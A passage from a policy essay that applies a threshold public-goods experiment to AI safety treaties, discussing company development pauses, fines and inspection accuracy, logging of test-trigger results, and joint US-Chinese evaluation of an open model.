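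These pauses show that a leading company can halt its most valuable work at short notice and use the time well, but also that the company itself decides when to restart. Both pauses were short and came after something had already gone wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after the second one.

### Whether an agreed number would help

A treaty that replaced the unknown danger level with an agreed trigger would not alone change the incentives that Barrett and Dannenberg studied. If ten players agree on 150 chips when the real threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a player who holds back one chip still saves €1 and gives up 20 cents. Groups in their experiment could already agree on a target by talking, and it did not help.

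An agreed number helps because everyone then knows what to punish. In the game, a fine of 80 cents for each missing chip would make contributing worthwhile, and that is much less than the €15 loss it would prevent. If inspectors caught only half of those who held back, the fine would have to be €1.60. The penalty needed depends on what a player gains by cheating and how likely others are to notice, so no one has to know where the real threshold is. With AI, the gain could be enormous. The fines of $1 million a day in the Senate bill on testing would not deter a company that expected billions from a model just over the trigger.

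The governments testing nuclear weapons faced no fine, but each knew that the other would resume large tests if it did. Iran stood to lose its relief from sanctions. Anthropic had no such assurance about its competitors, and it is the only one of the three that gave up its limit without anyone else first breaking a promise to it. These cases fit the experiment, but three are too few to establish a rule.

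Researchers could test the idea cheaply by rerunning the game with the threshold between 100 and 200. Some groups would set a binding target with no penalty, others would add a fine, and a third set would have the fine but with inspectors who sometimes miscounted the chips. If the fine worked only with accurate inspectors, spending on better AI tests would improve compliance more than spending on locating the line.

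Company behaviour would be easier to judge from records than from announcements. An outside evaluator could log when each test result exceeded a trigger, when the restricted work stopped, and who approved restarting it. After a dozen such results, a regulator would know whether developers respond to test scores or only to accidents.

Governments could also copy the joint experiments before they have a treaty to ratify. American and Chinese testers could each measure the same freely downloadable model, such as DeepSeek-V3, with their own tasks and software, and compare results. Neither would have to reveal a secret system. If one side got 40 hours and the other 80, they could look for the cause of the difference before a treaty depended on the result.
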